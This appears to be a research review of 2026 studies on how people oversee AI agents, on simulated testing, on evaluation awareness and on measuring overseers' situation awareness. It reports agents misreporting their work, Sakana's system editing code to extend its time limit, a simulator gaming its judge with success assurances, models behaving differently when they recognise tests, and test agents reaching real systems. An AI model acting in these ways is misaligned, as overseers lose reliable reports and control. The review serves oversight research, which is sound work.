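The FaithDetector and AgentMonBench scores measure automated monitors, and neither team tested whether those monitors help people oversee agents better. An overseer might ignore a correct alert, accept a false one, or misunderstand the evidence. They might also stop checking claims that the monitor has not flagged, although about one in 30 of those claims was unfaithful in FaithDetector's test. People may check less carefully when a system usually catches errors, as with the engine monitor in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's flight simulator.

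## What people catch and miss when they review AI agents, 2026

In 2026 several research groups asked people to review an agent's work, some of it wrong, and recorded what they noticed. Others interviewed or observed people who oversee agents in their jobs. Most of this evidence concerns review after the agent has finished. Most of the experiments varied how a record was summarised or laid out, and one varied whether tests exposed a fault. None of them deliberately delayed information.

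### A log that disagreed with the shopping cart

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser for its user. It shows its plan, a description of each action, screenshots and a final summary. The user can edit the plan or take over the browser at any point.

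In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Even with a person helping, 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task failed, as did 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two. Checking the cart would have exposed the mismatch.

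In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days, and the three people who spotted this disagreed about which price was right to use: the average, the maximum or the weekend price.

The agent was slow, so eight of the 12 participants said they would want to leave it running and return later to review its work. One said it was hard to go back after missing the moment to check. The researchers did not vary this delay, so the study does not show how much harm it does.

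### Three ways to summarise a run

Most participants found the log long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays:

- **Flowchart.** Boxes and arrows show the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation.** A short text justifies the answer, and clicking on underlined phrases opens the supporting screenshots.
- **Requirements and assumptions.** A checklist shows what must be true for the answer to be correct. Below it is a list of choices the agent made by itself, such as assuming that the family wanted no guest passes.

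Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could always open the full log.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

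The ranking is tentative because the researchers tested each design on a different set of three tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so only six judgements separate the best design from the worst. People also spent longest with the requirements list and opened the full log more often with it, which may have helped them as much as the list did.

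The researchers wrote all three summaries by hand and followed the agent's log even where it was wrong. If the agent falsely claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick. Software that builds a checklist from an agent's account would repeat such false claims, which are common in agents' work reports.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the matching passages and screenshots in the log. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

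The researchers measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, which compares it with the usual spread of the data:

*g* = small-sample correction × (mean with new interface − mean with original) / standard deviation

When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

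Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18). One can work out the counts behind these percentages from the published averages:

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Mean confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Mean confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

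The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers that people no longer rejected. They caught no more of the wrong ones.

The change in confidence may matter more. With the original interface, people felt less sure after accepting a wrong answer than after accepting a right one, so doubt was a useful sign to check again. With the new interface, they felt about equally sure in both cases. Confidence after missing an error was higher with the new interface (*g* = 0.85), but this estimate rests on only 11 missed errors per interface. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The interval for the time saved includes zero.

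Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that wrongly ticked requirements contributed to the false confidence. They also note that participants could use the web freely and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### Silent defects in code

People can also miss errors when they have complete and current information. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which the tests did not expose. Participants could read, run and edit all the code, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic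 functions.

The researchers distinguish between three meanings of oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. The researchers measured it through ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people do to gather evidence, such as reading the code, running their own examples or questioning the agent.
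- **Effective oversight** is whether they find and fix the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, but participants' confidence hardly changed. In the first round of tasks, it averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager would learn little from comparing different reviewers' ratings, because people use the scale differently.

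People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so these figures do not show that slower checking alone finds more defects.

### Where checking broke down

One task was to total a customer's charges and refunds. The defective code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, nor would testing a cancelled charge, although the requirements covered cancelled charges. Testing a £20 charge followed by a £20 refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero and the code would give £20. To catch the defect by testing, a person had to think of a case where correct and defective code would give different results.

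Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got:

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Made any check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a specific risk in the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages. The biggest loss came when people checked without a specific target, for instance by asking the agent to "check" its code. A record of their activity would have looked like oversight. In five tasks, people produced the evidence but did not realise what it meant, as happened to some of Manzey's participants with contradictory readings.

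After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions were wrong. In the second round they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they interpreted the evidence better. Practice may explain some of the gain.

A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the researchers treat it as suggestive.

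More skilled programmers fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### How developers oversee agents at work

The laboratory tasks were short, and participants knew they were in a study. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about their daily work with coding agents. Twelve of them worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it as it works and reviewing the result.

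Developers rarely watched agents work live. The researchers think this is because they broke their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. The finding may not hold for agents that run for hours. When developers did watch, they mostly skimmed, and some took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after being corrected midway, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

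When developers reviewed the agent's code afterwards, they found it harder to understand than code they had written themselves. Each time they asked for a correction, they felt they had to reread everything, because the agent might have changed other parts too.

To cope, they used four shortcuts:

1. They read the agent's plan in place of its code. This fails if the agent departs from the plan or carries out a step badly.
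2. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Silent defects get past this shortcut.
3. They skimmed outputs, explanations and lists of changes for anything odd. A plausible error does not look odd.
4. They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents this way can expose an error that only one of them makes, but not one that both make.

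Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. One developer instead approved every line because their colleagues relied on them to know exactly what the code did. The interviews cannot show how many errors each shortcut lets through.

### Right numbers from a wrong method

In science, an overseer may have to reject a correct number because the agent got it by an unacceptable method. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that most "AI scientist" systems leave people to define the problem, audit and approve. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed this auditing in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks.

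One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. If three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second, this method gives the correct average of 10 only if the agent picks the second fly. The researchers found the fault only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

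The laboratory's lead researcher also used a graph as a quick check on an analysis of leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, there is an error earlier in the analysis. But small errors may not show in the graph. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

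Passi and Singh discuss this graph as a form of live monitoring, but the team usually examined outputs and records after each run. Passi and Singh did not measure how a delay between the agent's work and the review affected what people found.

Steering here means the work people do before a run, such as setting limits and agreeing on a plan. Limits help only if the system keeps to them. When the company Sakana AI tested its automated research system, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

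### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

Half of the participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's second study explained at least one mistaken acceptance by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The developers who read plans instead of code relied on a similar inference. Overseers seem to compare the agent's steps with what they would have done themselves and, when the steps match, conclude that the agent carried them out correctly and that the result is right.

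An agent's choice of steps doesn't show whether it carried them out correctly. To work out the saving on aquarium passes, you look up the prices, multiply the ticket price by the number of visits and subtract the price of the pass. The agent that guessed the youth price followed the same outline, so a flowchart of its work would look much the same whether it had found the price or invented it.

A reasonable-looking process can be weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and its process looks reasonable for 95 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones. An overseer who accepts everything that looks reasonable accepts 175 answers, of which 54% are right, compared with 50% if they accepted all 200. Now suppose the overseer checks prices against the official website, and 95 right answers and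 10 wrong ones pass. Of those 105 answers, 90% are right.

A view of the process can still expose a missing step. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a diagram of an agent's workflow with an ordinary chat record. In one task, the agent read a list of existing reviews but did not use it to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. The error was hard to spot in the spreadsheet, but the diagram showed no link between the two steps. In another task, the agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as a real European location. The diagram helped less with this error because the agent had taken the expected step but got the fact wrong.

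Nobody has directly tested whether a reasonable-looking process makes people accept wrong answers by varying the process while keeping the wrong answer the same. The evidence comes mainly from people's accounts of their own decisions. In Grunde-McLaughlin's third study, participants mentioned a reasonable process less often but still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so other causes, such as overlooking a detail on a busy screenshot, must also contribute.

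### Whether summaries help or weaken the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that current agents wear down the people who oversee them. An agent produces more than anyone can follow and keeps asking for approval, so people start to approve without reading. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they also lose skills they no longer practise. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on people's approvals, tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and the agents learn to produce accounts that discourage scrutiny.

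In the experiments, people who reviewed agents' work missed many errors and often felt confident anyway, which supports part of this argument. But the feedback loop is still a hypothesis, because none of the experiments followed people long enough to show whether their skills declined. Dissanayake's participants got better between rounds, after seeing their mistakes.

Those who favour summaries reply that nobody will read the full record. Without a summary, most overseers would in practice read almost nothing. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages (7,230 words) to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Reading them would take about half an hour. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) makes the same point about research agents that write tens of thousands of lines of code, and provides "audit agents" that answer a scientist's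 questions about the work. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) offers visual overviews of whole collections of agent-produced research.

In 72% of the failed runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the full record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A display that led a person to that evidence could prevent some failures.

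There is some evidence that better displays do this. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a test with ten records of real coding sessions. People answered questions about what the agent had done, where an error lay or what had caused it, and were faster and more accurate with a visual display than with the coding tool's own log. However, anyone asked where an error lies knows that there is one. Overseers usually have to suspect an error before they look for it, and most of Dissanayake's participants who missed a silent defect never produced evidence that could have exposed it.

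These results are compatible, because a good summary helps people understand a run and find what they are looking for but does not reliably make them suspicious. An audit agent has the same limit, since the scientist must know what to ask it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that better tools are necessary but not enough, because people need attention and skill to use them. It suggests that overseers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Like Bainbridge, it also suggests that they regularly do the task themselves. Another proposal is to plant known errors in agents' work to test whether overseers catch them. If visible failures make people briefly more alert, telling reviewers about each planted error they missed might have a similar effect. But employers could also use the results to judge staff, and the paper warns that such monitoring amounts to workplace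 surveillance.

Oversight can also reduce the number of errors people have to catch. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than their ability to correct them.

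## Testing AI agents in simulation, 2023 to 2026

An overseer who cannot follow an agent live can still learn about it beforehand by running it in a simulation. The overseer can rehearse a particular plan before approving or rejecting it, or predict more generally how the agent will behave on tasks it has not yet been given. General predictions are harder because the simulation has to respond realistically to whatever the agent tries, and the agent has to behave in the simulation as it would outside it. Nearly all the evidence in this section measures how accurate the simulations were, and none of it measures whether people made better decisions with them.

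### Rehearsing a drive on Mars

In December 2025 the Perseverance rover made the first two AI-planned drives on another world. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way and nobody can steer the rover live. Human planners normally choose a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the whole plan at once. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints for these drives, using orbital images and data on the slope of the ground.

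Before sending the plan, engineers ran the drive commands through a digital twin of the rover to make sure the commands were fully compatible with its flight software. They checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings a spacecraft reports about itself. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

The figure of 500,000 is the number of readings, not the number of different situations. Such a check can reveal a command that the software would mishandle, but not soft sand that is missing from the twin's data. The rover also compares possible paths as it drives, so it made some choices after the rehearsal. NASA published a map of the planned and actual routes for the second drive, so engineers can see where they differ. Two successful drives cannot show how often the AI would propose a bad route, and NASA's account mentions no error found using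 the twin.

A Mars drive is well suited to rehearsal because the plan is complete before the rover moves and the ground barely changes between the rehearsal and the drive. A software agent usually chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. If a flight has seats available during the rehearsal but sells out an hour later, the agent will have to make choices that nobody rehearsed.

### Using a language model in place of real tools

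To predict an agent's behaviour in general, developers need to test it on many tasks with many tools, and building a working copy of every tool is expensive. In 2023 Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, in which a language model writes what each tool would have returned. This is called tool emulation. A prompt in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) shows how a recent emulator works:

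1. The agent sends a tool call, such as a request to delete a file.
2. The emulator receives the call, the interaction so far, the list of available tools and the user's aim.
3. It checks that the tool exists and that the call has the right arguments. If not, it writes an error message.
4. If the call is valid, it writes a realistic result, and the agent continues as if the tool had run.

ToolEmu emulates tools, so no real files are deleted, and a tester can add a tool just by describing it. But the emulator can make an agent look more dangerous than it is. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 31.2% for ToolEmu, meaning that human reviewers judged that about 31 of every 100 failures it flagged could not have happened with real tools. The rate does not include failures that ToolEmu missed. The same survey found that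 more realistic tests consistently report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic tests of similar risks, so emulation may also make agents look safer than they are.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) gave four OpenAI models 320 tasks with both real and simulated tools and counted how often the models fabricated tool use. The rates with real and simulated tools differed by only 2.2 percentage points overall, but by 8.8 points for GPT-4.1. This was an easy test for an emulator, because a model that invents a tool's result never receives one from the emulator. Most of the differences arose before any tool had run, so the comparison provides little evidence about behaviour that depends on what the tool returns.

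### Plausible replies and wrong states

When an agent cancels an order, a real shop's software sends a confirmation, removes the order from the shipping list and returns the item to stock. A language model emulating that software might write the right confirmation but fail to update the stock. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models for this kind of error, using 400 tool calls from 167 simulated environments. They gave each model the tool's code and the complete state of the environment before the call, then asked for the tool's reply and every change to the state. They ran the code to get the correct answers.

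When a call changed nothing, the models almost always left the state unchanged, but their accuracy fell sharply when the state had to change. With one or two changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote exactly the right reply 80% of the time but got the new state right only 22% of the time. With seven to twelve changes, it got the state right 4% of the time.

The scoring was strict, since one wrong detail counted as a failure, and some details depended on things like clock times that a model might have no way to infer. The models also answered without extended reasoning. But many emulators have a harder task, because they must work out the current state from the conversation. An overseer who reads the record of such a test sees the confirmation but no sign that the stock is wrong.

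Emulators can also report false errors. In *SynthTools* (2025), an automated check judged 94% of simulated replies correct, and the most common mistake was an error message in response to a valid call. Even at a low error rate, a long run is more likely to include a mistake. But the mistakes were concentrated in a few tools, and 57% of the tools had none. A tester who knows which tools are error-prone can discount the runs that used them.

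Developers have tried to make emulators more accurate by using records of real tools. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with 50 real interactions with Lark, a workplace app. A version based only on the documentation produced generic error messages, while one based on observed behaviour reproduced the app's specific error codes. The simulator in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) keeps the state in a structured record and uses rules reconstructed from real traces. It must submit each state change separately from the text the agent sees, so a tester could compare the two.

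### A simulator that learned to add assurances

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that the Qwen team trained to simulate seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, web search and Android phones. The team used it mainly to train agents, but its ability to produce rare problems on request could also help testers. In one example, the simulator has to let a large software package finish downloading, then make the installation fail because the disk is full.

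In the last stage of training, a second language model judged each of the simulator's replies, giving it 1 to 5 points for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and training reinforced replies with high scores. The simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making its replies closer to what the real environment would have returned.

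In a safety test, an assurance like this would be a false report from the tool. An agent that never checks its work might seem reliable because the simulated tool keeps confirming success, whereas the real tool might return only a number or a partial result. A person reading the record would see the same confirmation. The Qwen team found the problem while training the simulator and did not set out to measure its effect on safety tests.

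The team made three changes:

- A tenth of the reward came from program code that marked a reply right or wrong, which praise could not influence.
- Where a reply had only one correct form, such as the contents of a file, the judge required an exact match, so added praise earned nothing.
- Software passed only the predicted reply to the judge, so the simulator could not win points by praising itself in its reasoning.

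Accuracy remained a problem. The larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.7 out of 100 on the team's own benchmark of 2,170 examples, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored 37.8 on web search, where replies depend on facts that keep changing. Three judges all rated factuality the weakest of five qualities across the models tested.

### Predicting behaviour from real conversations

Developers can also make a test more realistic by starting from real tasks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

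1. Researchers sample past conversations with a released model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. Other models check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and look for new ones.
4. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to real use and compare the results.

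Tests of the method covered four GPT-5 releases and about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older test with difficult prompts also covers, the new method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older test. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model, partly because little had changed.

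The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The forecast could have been wrong because people used GPT-5.4 differently from its predecessor, or because the test environment differed from the real one. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own conversations after release. The model and conversations then matched real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the environment. This gap explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate replies, which they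 have since fixed.

The method will usually miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Agents are harder to test this way because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm researchers want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used tool emulation for about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own staff. They gave the emulator the results from the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. The copy of the code let the emulator run many commands instead of guessing their results.

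In a test of realism, a model based on GPT-5.4 was given one real and one simulated continuation of the same run and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the emulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, Liu and colleagues found that a reply that looks real can still come with a wrong state, and a stronger model might detect differences that this one missed.

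### When an agent recognises a test

A language model, unlike a rover, may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Even if every simulated tool works perfectly, the overseer then learns how the agent behaves when it believes it is in a test, which may not match how it behaves in real use.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to write type hints, notes in Python code that state what kind of data to expect, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Someone who only tested the model would wrongly conclude that it always writes them. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that altering awareness of being tested also changed safety-related behaviour in models without such training. The size and direction of the change differed between models, so testers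 cannot apply one standard correction.

Conventional tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

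Tests can underestimate how often an agent misbehaves if the agent recognises them as tests. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of tasks it believes are real and 0.1% of tasks it believes are tests. Suppose also that it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. It would then misbehave about 119 times in 100,000 test tasks and about 1,905 times in 100,000 real tasks. The tests would therefore underestimate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 16, and running more of them would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

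The 98.9% figure comes from a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that was asked for its judgement afterwards, so it does not show that the model was thinking about tests while it worked. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned being in an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of the tests designed to detect misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These percentages may understate how often the model noticed a test, because it can notice one without writing that it has.

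Tests built from real conversations gave the model fewer clues that it was being tested. On all three of Williams and colleagues' measures of awareness, the results were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. Reusing real conversations therefore reduces the mismatch with real use, both in the tasks and in the agent's beliefs about them.

### When developers learned that tests had reached real systems

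Developers can also be wrong about the test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had reached real systems, although the developers had presumed the tests were isolated. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

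| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest date given | 26 May (internet access); 11 July (Hugging Face's systems) | April |
| Developer identified what had happened | 20 July | 24 July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |

OpenAI's models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the evaluation organisation METR, covers events from 26 June to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection a week after the end of the period the report covers.

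In late May, one OpenAI team saw almost immediately that an agent had used the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing then resumed. For those leaders, the delay lasted more than five weeks.

Anthropic and the outside company that ran its tests both believed the models had no internet access. Anthropic began checking on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and reviewed 141,006 test runs. It found six runs that had reached the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, so the belief had been wrong for at least 12 weeks. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

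The test records had existed all along, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly. It also says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Those checks could have corrected the mistaken belief before any model started work. Live monitoring could have cut the delay from months to minutes if someone had been looking for connections that were not supposed to exist.

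## How the effect on oversight is measured

Most tests of simulators and digital twins measure how closely the model matches the real system. A close match helps oversight only if it leads someone to a better decision, so experimenters have to test the person as well. Most methods for doing this come from research on pilots and plant operators, but they also suit people who oversee AI agents.

### Four separate measurements

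Suppose an agent has been clearing out a shared folder and has deleted the only backup of a database. An experimenter could measure four things:

- **Fidelity of the state model.** Does the summary mention the deletion? For remote machines, measures of how old or wrong the information is also belong here.
- **Accuracy of the overseer's picture.** Does the overseer know that the backup is gone?
- **Quality and timing of the decision.** Does the overseer stop the agent before it empties the recycle bin?
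- **Calibration of confidence.** Is the overseer less sure when they are wrong?

Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the next. The summary may mention the deletion, but the overseer may skip that line. An overseer who reads it may still stop the agent too late or feel certain that another copy exists.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. The association is not strong enough for an experimenter to measure one and infer the other. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* likewise warns against judging remote drivers' awareness from their driving.

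### Freezing the task to question the overseer

Endsley developed the best-known test of a person's picture in the late 1980s and called it the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). She explains how to run it in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), the proceedings of a conference:

1. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment and blanks the displays.
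2. The participant answers questions about what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A computer picks these at random from a list that covers everything the job requires people to know.
3. After a set time, often two minutes, the simulation resumes.
4. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's own data. An answer within a tolerance counts as correct, such as a speed within 10 miles per hour of the true one. An expert who has all the information judges answers that the computer cannot check.

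For the agent in the example, the questions might be which files it has deleted, whether anyone could restore them, and which folder it will open next.

The random choices keep the test from changing what overseers pay attention to. If every freeze included a question about deletions, overseers would start to watch for deletions, and their scores on that question would rise, perhaps only because they had stopped watching something else.

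The experimenter also has to decide how to score an overseer fairly when the overseer's information is poor. In Garland and Endsley's volume, Charles Billings separates ideal awareness, which matches reality perfectly, from attainable awareness, which is the best anyone could do with the information available. Suppose an overseer answers ten questions about the agent, and the summary contains enough information to answer seven. If the overseer gets five right without guessing, three of the lost points are due to the summary and two to the overseer. A better summary could recover the first three. For the other two, Billings would look at how the display presents the information or how the overseer was trained.

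Delay can be scored the same way. If the display is five minutes behind, an overseer who correctly describes the folder as it was five minutes ago has read the display well, even if the description is now wrong.

### Objections to the freeze method

The most common objection to freezing a task is that it changes how people do the task. Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions. The pilots knew there would be no freeze in a third of the missions. They expected one in the rest, but it came in only half of those. They shot down almost the same number of aircraft in all three conditions. They were shot down slightly more often when they expected a freeze that never came, but the difference was not significant. With only six pilots, the test could easily have missed a small effect.

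*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) summarises 14 earlier reviews, which disagree about whether SAGAT is intrusive. One review included 11 studies that tested whether SAGAT harmed performance or workload, and none found harm. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that followed the intended procedure. These percentages may be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no difference. Evidence on the method's reliability was scarce and mixed.

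Another objection is that blanking the screen turns the exercise into a memory test. An overseer with the trace open on a second monitor only needs to know where to look up which files the agent deleted, not remember them. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) therefore asks questions during the task, with the displays on, and records how quickly people answer. According to Moens and colleagues, SPAM detected expected differences in only 64% of studies, and it harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies where this was checked.

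In experiments on delay, experimenters who freeze the agent while they question the overseer must also freeze the messages in transit. Otherwise, the late messages keep arriving until the overseer's information is up to date, and the delay disappears.

Most studies in Moens and colleagues' review found no significant correlation between people's ratings of their own awareness and their scores on questions asked while the task is frozen. The ratings are simpler to collect, but they seem to reflect people's confidence and workload, and people who have just succeeded tend to rate their awareness higher.

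### Hits, false alarms and willingness to raise the alarm

Decisions about whether a run is good or bad have four possible outcomes. Flagging a bad run is a hit and passing it is a miss. Flagging a good run is a false alarm and passing it is a correct rejection.

Signal detection theory uses these outcomes to separate how well people can tell bad runs from good ones from how readily they raise the alarm. It treats each run as producing some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Bad runs produce more on average, but the amounts overlap, and the reviewer flags any run above a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written *d'*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

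*d'* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to raise the alarm.

In an invented example, reviewers judge 100 runs, of which 20 are bad. They do this once with full traces and once with summaries.

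| | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs caught | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| False alarms | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Correct judgements | 84 | 87 |
| *d'* | 1.53 | 1.83 |
| *c* | 0.51 | 1.04 |

Summaries look better on both overall accuracy and sensitivity, but the reviewers who used them missed three more bad runs because they were much more reluctant to flag a run.

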